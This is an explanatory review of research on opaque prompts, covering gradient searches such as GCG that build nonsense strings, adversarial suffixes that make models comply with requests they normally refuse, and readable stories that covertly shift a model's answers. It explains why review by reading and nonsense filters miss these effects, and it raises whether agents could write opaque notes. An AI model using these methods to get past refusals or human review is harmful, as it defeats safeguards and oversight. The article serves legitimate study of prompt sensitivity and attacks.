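# Optimized and adversarial prompts whose effects cannot be read from their text

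## Readable text and predictable effects are different things

A large language model is a program that takes a prompt, such as a question, a list of instructions or a report to summarize, and writes the text that comes next. Most prompts do roughly what their wording suggests, but researchers have also found strings of nonsense that change how a model behaves, and ordinary paragraphs about a morning walk that change its answer to an ethical question. These are opaque prompts, meaning that a careful human reader cannot tell from their text what effect they will have on the model.

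Some opaque prompts come from attackers, and others come from programs that search for prompts with higher test scores. It is an open question whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) could drift into writing opaque prompts in their own notes.

### What a model receives

Before a model receives text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens, dividing "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". For Anthropic's Claude models, a token covers about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*.

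A token's number is only a label. To compute with a token, the model looks up its embedding, a list of learned numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Open models often use 4,096 coordinates per token. Tokens with related meanings, such as "cat" and "kitten", lie near each other, but the individual coordinates need not match anything people have a word for. Everything after this step is arithmetic on those lists, and it works on any sequence of tokens, including random word fragments.

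The context is everything the model reads before it answers. It includes the user's prompt and can also include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier conversation, retrieved documents and stored notes. The model processes all of this together, even a story unrelated to the question.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so two answers from the same model can differ only because the input text differed or because models usually pick their words with some randomness.

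### Probabilities and log-odds

The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. For a longer continuation, these probabilities multiply. If "wooden" has a probability of 0.2 in some context, and "bench" has a probability of 0.5 after "wooden" is added, then "wooden bench" has a probability of 0.1. Searching for a prompt therefore means keeping the weights fixed and varying the context to find text that makes a chosen continuation more probable.

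When only two answers matter, researchers often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If the two probabilities p and 1 − p add up to one, the conversion is

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), and back again, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether it is right to cause one harm if that prevents five greater harms. They placed a six-sentence story about a walk before the question. With the original story, the model answered "yes" with a probability of 6%, which in log-odds is ln(0.06/0.94), or about −2.75. When they replaced each sentence with a paraphrase, the probability of "yes" rose to 99.93%, or log-odds of about +7.26, a shift of 10 units.

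The log-odds scale is useful because it shows how small effects can add up, which is hard to see in percentages. One extra unit raises the probability of an answer from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

### Fluency and transfer

The same probabilities can be used to measure fluency, meaning how natural a text is according to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity, which is calculated by averaging the negative logarithm of each token's probability and then undoing the logarithm. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random fragments score very high. Perplexity does not measure how a text will affect an answer, so the paraphrased story about the walk can be perfectly good English without that revealing its effect.

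Transfer, where a prompt found on one model has the same effect on another, varies a great deal. The prompts in *Model Hypnosis* kept their direction of effect on most pairs of models. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) found weaker transfer for readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task. Prompts found for OLMo-3-7B gave that model 89.7% on a set of school mathematics problems, but gave Qwen3.5-0.8B only 37.8%, compared with the 53.2% it reached with prompts found for it. An effect that fails to transfer probably depends on quirks of one model, which a reader could not know from the text.

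### Two questions about a prompt

A person may be able to read a prompt but not tell from it what the model will do, although people tend to assume that the first ability implies the second. All four combinations of readable or unreadable text and predictable or unpredictable effects occur.

| | A reader would predict the effect | A reader would not predict the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable text** | "Always pick the first answer": Qwen3.5-27B chooses option A on 92% of hard science questions (Batorski and colleagues) | A paraphrased story about a walk: Qwen3-8B's "yes" to an unrelated moral question goes from 6% to 99.93% (Boix-Adsera and Tessler) |
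| **Nonsense** | Gibberish with no visible benefit: Llama-3.2-1B gets 29% of the science questions right, close to guessing (Batorski and colleagues) | Gibberish with a large benefit: Qwen3.5-27B gets 55% right, against 41% with the best of seven standard prompting methods (Batorski and colleagues) |

The right-hand column holds the opaque prompts. An unreadable prompt is an opaque prompt whose text is nonsense. The story is a readable prompt with a hidden effect, because its text makes sense but does not state or suggest what it makes the model do.

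The gibberish prompts kept a little plain English to set the answer's format, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the nonsense. Adversarial suffixes, strings that make a model comply with requests it normally refuses, are a clearer example. The inert gibberish is in the table's left column only because most people would guess that nonsense does nothing. That guess is right by luck, since nobody could tell the inert gibberish from the effective gibberish by looking at it.

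A reader can fully understand even the plain instruction and still mispredict its effect. On an easier set of science questions, OLMo-3-7B chose option A only 24% of the time when told "Always pick the first answer", about what chance would give with four options.

### What reviewers take for granted

Companies usually check a system prompt before release by reading it. So do security teams looking for hidden commands in a web page, and developers who open an agent's stored notes to see what it has "learned". Reading shows what the text asks for, and it catches many faults because a plain instruction to do something harmful is visible in the text.

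Reading a prompt misses effects that don't come from any instruction in it. No sentence in the paraphrased story is suspicious, and no single word choice has to matter much. Boix-Adsera and Tessler point out that a defense that searches for explicit instructions or forbidden strings may find nothing in such a text. A filter for nonsense would also miss it, because the text is readable.

Language models may be no better than people at predicting a prompt's effects from its text. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they can write variations of a prompt but cannot assess which will work best. An agent that writes notes for its own later use may have the same limitation.

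### Early evidence: irrelevant instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models use instructions the way people do. They wrote more than 30 templates for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates gave a proper instruction. Others asked for the wrong task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark, such as a warning that over-boiled bonito flakes spoil the stock. A last group added no text to the two sentences.

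Given a few worked examples, the models learned as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions, and this held for models as large as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). Most of those runs changed the weights, so they mainly concern learning speed. The direct evidence on frozen weights comes from T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. With no examples, it scored 78% when the template put the question "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two sentences, the same as with a proper instruction. It would have scored 52.7% if it had been judging grammar. When a complaint about the inflections of Middle English replaced the instruction, it scored 72%.

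The wording of the prompts still affected the models, but not in the ways its meaning would lead a person to expect. Models did far worse with templates that added no text than with the rest, and T0++ without examples did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind. The answer words mattered even more than the template. When Webson and Pavlick made "no" stand for "follows" and "yes" for "does not follow", the median accuracy of a smaller model, ALBERT, was 22 points lower after 32 examples. Webson and Pavlick warned of an "illusion of instruction following", in which a user sees good answers and concludes that the model has understood the request.

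### Early evidence: formatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the separators, spacing, capitalization and item numbering of prompts on 53 tasks, leaving their meaning unchanged. Among ten random formats per task, the median difference in accuracy between the best and the worst was 7.5 percentage points, and with LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points. In one task, which asks for the type of stereotype in a passage, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. GPT-3.5 was steadier, with a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats, though its largest gap was 56.

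Research by Sclar and colleagues suggests that people may not be able to learn to predict such effects with practice. They took chains of three formats, each one small edit away from the last. Accuracy kept rising or kept falling along the chain in about a third of cases, which is what random ordering would give. Knowing the effect of the first edit therefore did not help predict the effect of the second. How well a format worked on one model was also a poor guide to how well it would work on another.

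### How much of this was the scoring?

The scoring method accounts for a good part of the large swings. Many tests score an answer by matching it against a rigid pattern, or by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, as Sclar and colleagues mostly did. A prompt can then lower the score without making the model's answers less correct. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on twelve templates and rescored the answers with another language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28, which fell to 0.005 under the new scoring.

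Mehta (2026) traced the same fault in detail in *Format Sensitivity Index*. When Phi-4 was asked to answer in JSON, a strict data format, it began 85% of its outputs with a formatting mark that the scoring program could not handle. It scored 0.7% accuracy. The average gap between the best and worst of five prompt formats was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B.

That is a serious correction to the headline figures, but it settles less about single answers, which are what someone reviewing a prompt usually cares about. An average score can stay the same when some answers become wrong and others become right. When Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of the answers, all twelve templates led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions. On the rest, at least one change of template changed whether the answer was right, even though the models were running without randomness.

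In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis covering four models, Sadrieh (2026) found that the pairing of a particular phrasing with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability in per-example results. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst throughout. A reviewer who knows that a wording does well on average therefore still does not know how it will affect the model's answer to the next question.

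Formatting still affects newer models, though on different tasks. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Format made little difference to how well they followed long lists of rules, and by 80 rules no model followed all of them in any format. But format did affect recall. With 128,000 tokens of invented facts in the context, one model's accuracy differed by as much as 48 points between four layouts of the same facts. Eliav had registered two predictions about which layouts would do best, and both failed. The best layout for one model and context length was the worst for another.

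## How a gradient search arrives at nonsense

Nonsense prompts usually come from a deliberate search, in which a program starts with an arbitrary string and swaps one token after another until the model produces a chosen output. The best-known program of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to make models comply with requests they normally refuse, but it works the same way on harmless targets. Cherepanova and Zou used it in *Talking Nonsense* (2024) to make chat models write the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines and lines from office emails.

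### The objective

One of their targets was the sentence "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." The search looks for the prompt that minimizes

loss = −ln p(target | prompt).

Because the tokens' probabilities multiply, the loss is the sum of their negative logarithms. If each token in a 15-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the whole sentence has a probability of 1 in 32,768 and the loss is 10.4; at 0.95 per token, the sentence's probability is 46% and the loss is 0.77. With randomness switched off, a model writes the most probable next token, so it reproduces the sentence once every target token is the most probable one in its place.

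### Ranking 640,000 swaps at once

Many of these experiments use Llama models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A 20-token prompt can take 32,000^20 forms, or about 10^90, too many for any program to try. Changing a single token of the current prompt gives only 20 × 32,000, or 640,000, possibilities, but testing them all would still take 640,000 runs of the model for each change.

GCG avoids most of those runs by using the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each input number. A prompt appears to have no such slopes, because its tokens are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount.

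The way around this is to write each token as a "one-hot" row of 32,000 entries, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying that row by the model's table of embeddings gives the same result as looking up the token's embedding, but a multiplication has slopes and a lookup does not. Running the calculation backward once (a backward pass) then gives a slope for every entry at every position. Swapping one token for another turns the old token's entry from 1 to 0 and the new one's from 0 to 1, so

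estimated change in loss = slope of the new token's entry − slope of the old token's entry.

If the old token's slope is 0.4 and the new token's is −1.1, the search estimates that the swap will lower the loss by 1.5. One backward pass gives this estimate for all 640,000 swaps.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes along a straight line. That is reasonable for a tiny step, but replacing a whole token is a large jump, and the loss may bend on the way. GCG therefore uses the slopes only to draw up a shortlist, and repeats these steps:

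1. Run the model forward on the current prompt to get the loss, and backward to get the slopes.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative slopes.
3. Create a batch of candidate prompts. Each one changes a single randomly chosen position, using a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on every candidate to get its exact loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from there.

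The method is "greedy" because it takes the best candidate in each round without planning ahead. It needs the model's weights to compute the slopes.

### How well the search works

The ranking is noisy. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured this in *ADAPT*, using similar searches to find text that strongly activates one internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that responds to something specific, such as text about magnets. Within the shortlist, tokens near the top were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than tokens near the bottom, although the largest improvements tended to come from the top. The slopes also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting marks.

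A greedy search can also get stuck in a local minimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though better prompts exist. The search picks each batch of candidates at random, so two runs can end at quite different strings. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated the search from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically spanned a range equal to 20% of the highest activation the feature reached in a large collection of ordinary text.

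The search often succeeds. With 20-token prompts, Cherepanova and Zou got Vicuna-7B to reproduce exactly 66% of their Wikipedia sentences, 40% of the headlines and 35% of the email lines. For LLaMA2-7B the rates were 40%, 29% and 20%, but adding ten tokens to the prompt raised the Wikipedia rate to 67%. Vicuna-7B reproduced 91% of targets of up to ten tokens but fewer than 20% of those longer than 22. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the output, because each later token depends heavily on the ones before it.

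### From flipped letters to whole prompts

The swap estimate is several years older than GCG. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to find the single letter whose replacement would most increase the error of a program that sorted news items by topic. Changing one letter in an item about Soweto changed the program's prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science and Technology", with 95% confidence. HotFlip estimated the effect of every possible change with one forward and one backward pass, whereas testing the changes directly takes a forward pass for each.

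HotFlip altered one text at a time. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) averaged the gradients over many texts to find one short string that would work on all of them. Three unrelated words placed before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of search to improve a model's performance. They wanted to know what RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, had already learned about sentiment. RoBERTa classified 85.2% of reviews correctly when the hand-written phrase "this movie was" stood between the review and the blank, and 91.4% when the search put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" in its place. Some of that gain may come from the answer words, which AutoPrompt also chose automatically.

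AutoPrompt used gradients to shortlist replacements and re-scored them with forward passes, but it picked one position in advance and tested replacements only there. GCG tests candidates across all positions. This change, which Zou and colleagues call seemingly minor, raised the rate at which Vicuna-7B exactly reproduced a given string from 25% to 88%.

### Searching for a prompt that imitates another

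A search can also target many outputs at once. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for strings that make a model behave as if it had received a particular ordinary prompt. For each of 100 everyday instructions, they had Vicuna-7B write 100 outputs, then used GCG to look for a new prompt that made those outputs as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

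This objective follows from a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original prompt and a candidate, it is

KL = average of [ln p(output | original) − ln p(output | candidate)],

where the average runs over outputs that the model writes in response to the original. It is zero only if the two prompts give every output the same probability. The first term doesn't depend on the candidate, so the search can ignore it and minimize the rest, which is the sum of −ln p(output | candidate) over the 100 outputs. That is the earlier loss with many targets in place of one.

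For the instruction "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a KL divergence of 3.7. Asked to guess the prompt from the same outputs, GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which scored 19.4. A typical output of the original instruction was about 40 times less probable under the nonsense prompt than under the instruction itself, and more than 200 million times less probable under GPT-4's question. These ratios cover whole outputs, so the difference per token is much smaller. GPT-4's version probably does badly because it doesn't specify exactly two ways.

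When Melamed and colleagues started the search from arbitrary tokens, it did about as well as GPT-4's guesses. Starting from one of those guesses produced a result closer to the original than starting from arbitrary tokens did in 90% of cases.

### Why the result is nonsense

The loss measures only the prompt's effect on the output. If swapping a word for a fragment of Hungarian lowers the loss by 0.01, the search makes the swap, and no later step is designed to make the prompt more like English again.

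Fluent strings are also extremely rare. Ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20 has roughly 20 plausible tokens at each step, which gives 20^20, or about 10^26, fluent prompts of 20 tokens, out of 10^90 possible strings of that length. By this rough estimate, one string in 10^64 is fluent, so a search that ignores fluency has practically no chance of ending on one.

Many different strings can also produce the same output, so a search can reach the target without finding a sensible prompt. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the exact inputs, each up to ten random tokens long, behind a small model's outputs. Given 25 tokens of output text, GCG found the original input 1.7% of the time and their own method, SODA, did so 3.6% of the time. SODA's success rate rose to 79.5% when they supplied the probabilities of all 50,257 possible next tokens. SODA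 can evidently find the right input when it has enough information to identify it, but a short piece of text rarely provides enough.

Word fragments make the strings look stranger, but they don't cause the incoherence. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of only whole words, and its optimized prompts were still incoherent. One that imitated a sentence about Tom playing in the grass began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz".

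When a search tries to imitate the effect of an English prompt, nonsense can't work better than the original prompt, whose KL divergence of zero is the lowest possible. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that with unlimited data the original prompt minimizes the loss, and that under mild conditions no other prompt does equally well. A search that returns nonsense has therefore missed a better, readable prompt.

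Hu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write number sequences under a short English system prompt, then searched for a prompt that made those sequences probable. The loss was 0.523 with no prompt and 0.410 with the original. GCG reached 0.470, a little under half of the original prompt's improvement. The tokens in GCG's prompts had an average negative log-likelihood of 11.70, compared with 2.80 for the original. If all of Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens were equally likely, the average would be 11.9, so by this measure GCG's prompts were about as improbable as random tokens.

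### Fluency penalties and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to add fluency to the objective:

total loss = −ln p(target | prompt) + λ × average of −ln p(prompt token | earlier prompt tokens).

The second term is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, weighted by λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the original search, while a very large λ would produce fluent text regardless of the target.

In the number-sequence experiment, a penalty of this kind lowered the negative log-likelihood of GCG's prompts from 11.70 to 4.38, but it also removed nearly all of their effect, raising the loss from 0.470 to 0.517, barely better than with no prompt. The original prompt was both more readable and more effective than the penalized ones, so a better solution existed and the search failed to find it. This failure is likely when the search swaps one token at a time, because turning one good sentence into another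 usually produces broken sentences along the way, and the penalty discourages those.

Melamed and colleagues found a smaller drawback to using a penalty. The search came closer to the original prompt without one in 70% of cases. They also tried removing about 15,000 tokens that did not occur in a collection of English text. This got rid of the odd characters without significantly affecting the imitation, but the results were still unreadable. For "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", one prompt began "conserplaninger eco'(friendly jak porei cities". The remaining 17,000 tokens still allow about 10^85 possible prompts of 20 tokens.

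A penalty can help when the answer is natural text and the evidence for it is clear. When Skapars and colleagues gave SODA full probabilities, adding a penalty raised its recovery rate from 95.7% to 98.1% for sentences from children's stories, but lowered it from 79.5% to 75.3% for random inputs.

More fluent text is not necessarily clearer. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters judge how well prompts for 60 features showed the pattern each feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly were generally clearer, even without the penalty. But the raters had seen a description and examples of each feature, so unlike someone reviewing an unknown prompt, they knew what to look for.

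Starting from natural text seems to work better than penalizing unnatural text. Cardoso and colleagues' search, also called ADAPT, first builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then mixes gradient swaps with swaps drawn from the model's predictions, and the penalty becomes strong only late in the search. It activated 70% of 486 features more strongly than GCG did, and the raters found its prompts clearer.

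### Soft prompts and rounding

All this difficulty comes from having to choose whole tokens. A soft prompt avoids this by using learned vectors in place of the token embeddings. With 20 positions and 4,096 coordinates each, it has 81,920 numbers that can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. Each step computes the slopes and moves every number slightly downhill.

Researchers can convert the resulting vectors to text by rounding each one to the nearest token embedding, but Hu and colleagues note that the strings are largely uninterpretable, even when individual tokens relate to the task. Training doesn't require the vectors to lie near any token embedding. The vocabulary is only 32,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a vector can be effective far from all of them. Rounding such a vector replaces it with a different input, which may not have the same effect.

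Soft prompts are not unique either, since different random starting points lead to different vectors. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) goes further, hypothesizing that for any text, some soft prompt rounds to exactly that text yet performs a given task almost as well as the best soft prompt. If so, a soft prompt that sorts film reviews could round to a recipe, and even a readable rounding is no evidence of what a soft prompt does.

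Rounding is more useful when the search tests the rounded text. SODA gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position, feeds the model the weighted mixture of embeddings, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. At every step it also picks the token with the largest weight at each position and computes the loss of that string. It stops early only if the string, not just the mixture, reproduces the output.

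## What models take from nonsense prompts

A nonsense string might work because of an accident in one model's weights. If so, it should do little on other models, and its parts should mean nothing on their own. The string might instead be damaged language, which the model handles much as it handles ordinary text. The difference matters because a reviewer could partly read damaged language but could learn what an accidental string does only by testing it.

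To find out what models take from nonsense prompts, researchers have broken the strings into parts, run them on other models and examined the models' internal activations. Much of this work predates 2025. *Talking Nonsense*, *Prompts have evil twins* and the first version of the most detailed analysis all appeared in 2023 or 2024. Most of the work used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, because gradient search requires access to the weights and a lot of computing power.

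### What the strings contain

The string that made LLaMA2-7B write the sentence about Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis began ":::wiki henrainenska oktober!!! what Road in" and included "Minnesota" a little later. Someone who already knows the output can recognize "Road", "Minnesota", the "hen" of Hennepin, and "wiki" for Wikipedia, where the sentence came from. The sentence itself never mentions Wikipedia, but Cherepanova and Zou often found "wiki" or "Wikipedia" in strings for Wikipedia sentences, and sometimes "news" or "title" in strings for headlines. They suggest that the search exploits associations the model learned in training.

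On average, only about 2 of the 20 tokens came from the target. Strings that shared more tokens with their target were not significantly more likely to work.

By perplexity, the strings looked random. The average negative log-likelihood per token was 11.73 for the nonsense strings, 11.56 for random tokens and 4.10 for natural prompts. Cherepanova and Zou found a little more order with conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain a token Y remains once the token X before it is known:

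H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / p(x)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighboring tokens. It was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the nonsense strings and 12.06 for natural prompts, so the nonsense strings had moved about a fifth of the way from random tokens toward natural language. That estimate is rough, since 800 prompts of 20 tokens contain only 16,000 tokens, half the size of the vocabulary.

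The strings could not make a model write arbitrary text. When the target was a random sequence of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. Cherepanova and Zou also tried 60 factual sentences about Harry Potter on a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The search succeeded for 36% of the sentences, compared with 66% on the original model. Both results suggest that the strings mostly steer a model toward text that already has a fairly high probability under that model, which takes much less information than specifying the text in full.

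A nonsense string can make a model more likely to produce a given text than a plain request does. For Wikipedia sentences, LLaMA2-7B gave each target token a typical probability of 55% after a nonsense string, and 15% after "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the sentence. Vicuna-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 77% after nonsense and 91% after the request. The LLaMA result may be weak evidence about understanding, because a chat model that opens with a polite phrase before repeating the sentence would score badly on this measure.

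### Removing tokens

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested what each token in a nonsense prompt contributes. They took passages from Wikipedia, had a model continue each one, and searched for a ten-token string that produced exactly the same continuation. Their main results cover 208 of these strings for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training data. They repeated the main tests on five other models from the Pythia and OLMo families.

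Rakotonirina and colleagues first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens each, so about a fifth of all tokens had no effect on the continuation. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and foreign characters made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that remained. They think the useless tokens are there because the search has to fill a fixed number of places. The share of strings they could shorten varied between models and was only 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct.

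This is compatible with Cherepanova and Zou's finding that removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of working strings. They chose the token at random, while Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for one they could safely remove. If a fifth of the tokens are useless, deleting one at random should damage the string about 80% of the time.

The last token could almost never be removed. One string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues." Another ended with an opening quotation mark, and the model continued with a critic's verdict on a film. Most neighboring pairs of tokens inside the strings never occurred in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation was about as common as pairs in natural text. A model predicts each token from the tokens before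 it, so it makes sense that the search would find a common pair where the string meets the continuation.

Melamed and colleagues reached a similar result in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), which covers 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and the small model with a whole-word vocabulary. They removed each token in turn and measured the resulting shift in the output distribution by KL divergence. One token usually had far more influence than the rest. In the nonsense version of the sentence about Tom playing in the grass, removing the final full stop shifted the distribution by 16.2, compared with 2.8 for the next most influential token, "Bee". The most influential tokens were mainly punctuation marks, typically at the end of the prompt, and nouns.

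Melamed and colleagues also compared the tokens with the training data of two of the models. The nonsense prompts contained rarer tokens than natural prompts did, and their tokens were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. They suggest that rare tokens may have a stronger signal during the search because a model has had less training on them, but they did not test that explanation.

### Replacing and shuffling

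Some tokens matter for their meaning, while others only need to fill a position. To separate the two, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried the 10,000 most frequent tokens from the training data in each position of the shortened strings. Most replacements changed the continuation badly, but 76% of tokens had at least one substitute that left it unchanged. The mean number of such substitutes per token was 303 and the median was 15, because a minority of tokens could be replaced with almost any other token.

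Rakotonirina and colleagues call the easily replaced tokens fillers. A filler's substitutes have little in common with one another. Tokens with few substitutes behave more like keywords. Their substitutes can be related to them in meaning, as "Irish" is to "Ireland" and "Iran" is to "Tehran", though the relation is often looser.

Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output, sometimes in a sensible way. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Among these single-word changes, the new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced. The effect is modest, but an arbitrary key to a memorized output would probably not produce it.

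An earlier test suggested the opposite. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues expected a few related words to produce each nonsense prompt's effect and the rest to be unnecessary. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token, and the outputs generally changed more for the nonsense prompts than for the natural ones, so the odd-looking tokens evidently contributed something. The two results are compatible, because the marker may be a poor substitute even where dozens of other tokens would work.

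Token order matters too, even though the strings have no grammar. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens and compared the new continuations with the old ones using BLEU, which measures overlapping wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.03 when they shuffled every token and 0.06 when they left the last one in place. They had expected the earlier tokens to work as keywords whose order matters little, but these scores contradict that. Shuffling also separates the pieces of words that the tokenizer had split, which may explain part of the effect.

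Whether natural or nonsense prompts are more sensitive to order depends on the model. Melamed and colleagues shuffled 100 pairs of prompts, each with one natural and one nonsense prompt, and checked which prompt's outputs changed more. On all the Pythia models, the natural prompt was more sensitive in every pair. On Mistral-7B it was more sensitive in only 25% of pairs, and on Vicuna-7B the two kinds of prompt were about equally sensitive.

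### Ordinary prompts under the same tests

Rakotonirina and colleagues then ran their tests on the Wikipedia passages. They could shorten more than 99% of them without changing the continuation, removing 61% of the tokens on average. Some surplus is unsurprising, since the passages were about four times as long as the nonsense strings, but 95% of the passages also lost tokens from their last ten. The remaining text was often telegraphic or had no grammatical structure.

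The other tests gave similar results. The last token of a natural passage was even harder to remove than that of a nonsense string. Natural passages also contained keywords, which had a few related substitutes, and fillers, which had many unrelated ones. Shuffling the passages gave BLEU scores of 0.02, or 0.03 with the last token left in place. In Melamed and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the influence of natural prompts also depended largely on punctuation and nouns.

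These are the best reasons to see nonsense strings as an extreme case of normal processing. If a model ignores more than half of an ordinary passage, much of the grammar that makes the passage readable to a person isn't needed for that output.

All these tests measure only whether the model writes the same short continuation, which averaged eight tokens in the main experiment. A word that doesn't affect a short continuation could still affect a longer answer.

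### Inside the model

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found that machine-made and human prompts activated different units in a model even when they led to similar outputs. The two kinds of prompt also produced different patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. One might expect such differences if nonsense prompts worked by accident. Kervadec and colleagues suggested, on preliminary evidence, that only natural prompts use the parts of the model that process language as such.

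In the 2025 experiments, Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal numbers at the last token of each prompt. The classifiers distinguished nonsense prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, even when given only a few of those numbers. They did little better than chance at telling two sets of natural prompts apart.

Melamed and colleagues then set the most informative numbers to zero, expecting this to hurt the nonsense prompts more than natural ones. In most layers, it changed the predictions for natural prompts about as much. The group's overview, George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, concludes that the evidence doesn't support the idea that a dedicated part of the model's internal space alone explains why the nonsense works.

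They also tracked how the predictions for each pair of prompts developed from layer to layer. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. Nonsense therefore produces different activations, but that is weak evidence that its effect is accidental, because the activations for a French prompt and its English translation would presumably differ too.

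### Trying the strings on other models

To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues took 100 nonsense prompts found on Vicuna-7B and gave them to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original English prompt.

| Model | Top rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 71 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
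| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

More than half of the prompts got the top rating on every model except Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini Pro did slightly better with them than the model they came from did. They transferred much better than the readable prompts unrelated to the task that Batorski and colleagues studied.

The likely reason is that these strings still referred to the task. The search had started from GPT-4's English guesses at the original prompts, and the results often kept words such as "aerate soil". The rating also measured only whether a response answered the prompt, and answering a prompt is easier than reproducing an exact sentence. A model that recognized a few keywords and wrote something helpful about them could score well.

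For 100 ordinary sentences, Melamed and colleagues searched for strings on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, this time starting from arbitrary tokens. Strings found on larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but they transferred less well in the other direction.

### Can a model answer questions about nonsense?

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, asking questions in plain English about a short text hidden in a nonsense string. They made the string by shuffling the text's words, inserting some exclamation marks, and using a gradient search to change tokens until two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could translate the string back into the original.

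One set of 100 texts gave facts about invented companies and people, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The other contained 100 easy arithmetic stories, where answering takes more than copying a word from the string.

| Average share of correct answers | Original text | Shuffled words with inserted marks | Optimized nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, the two models used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
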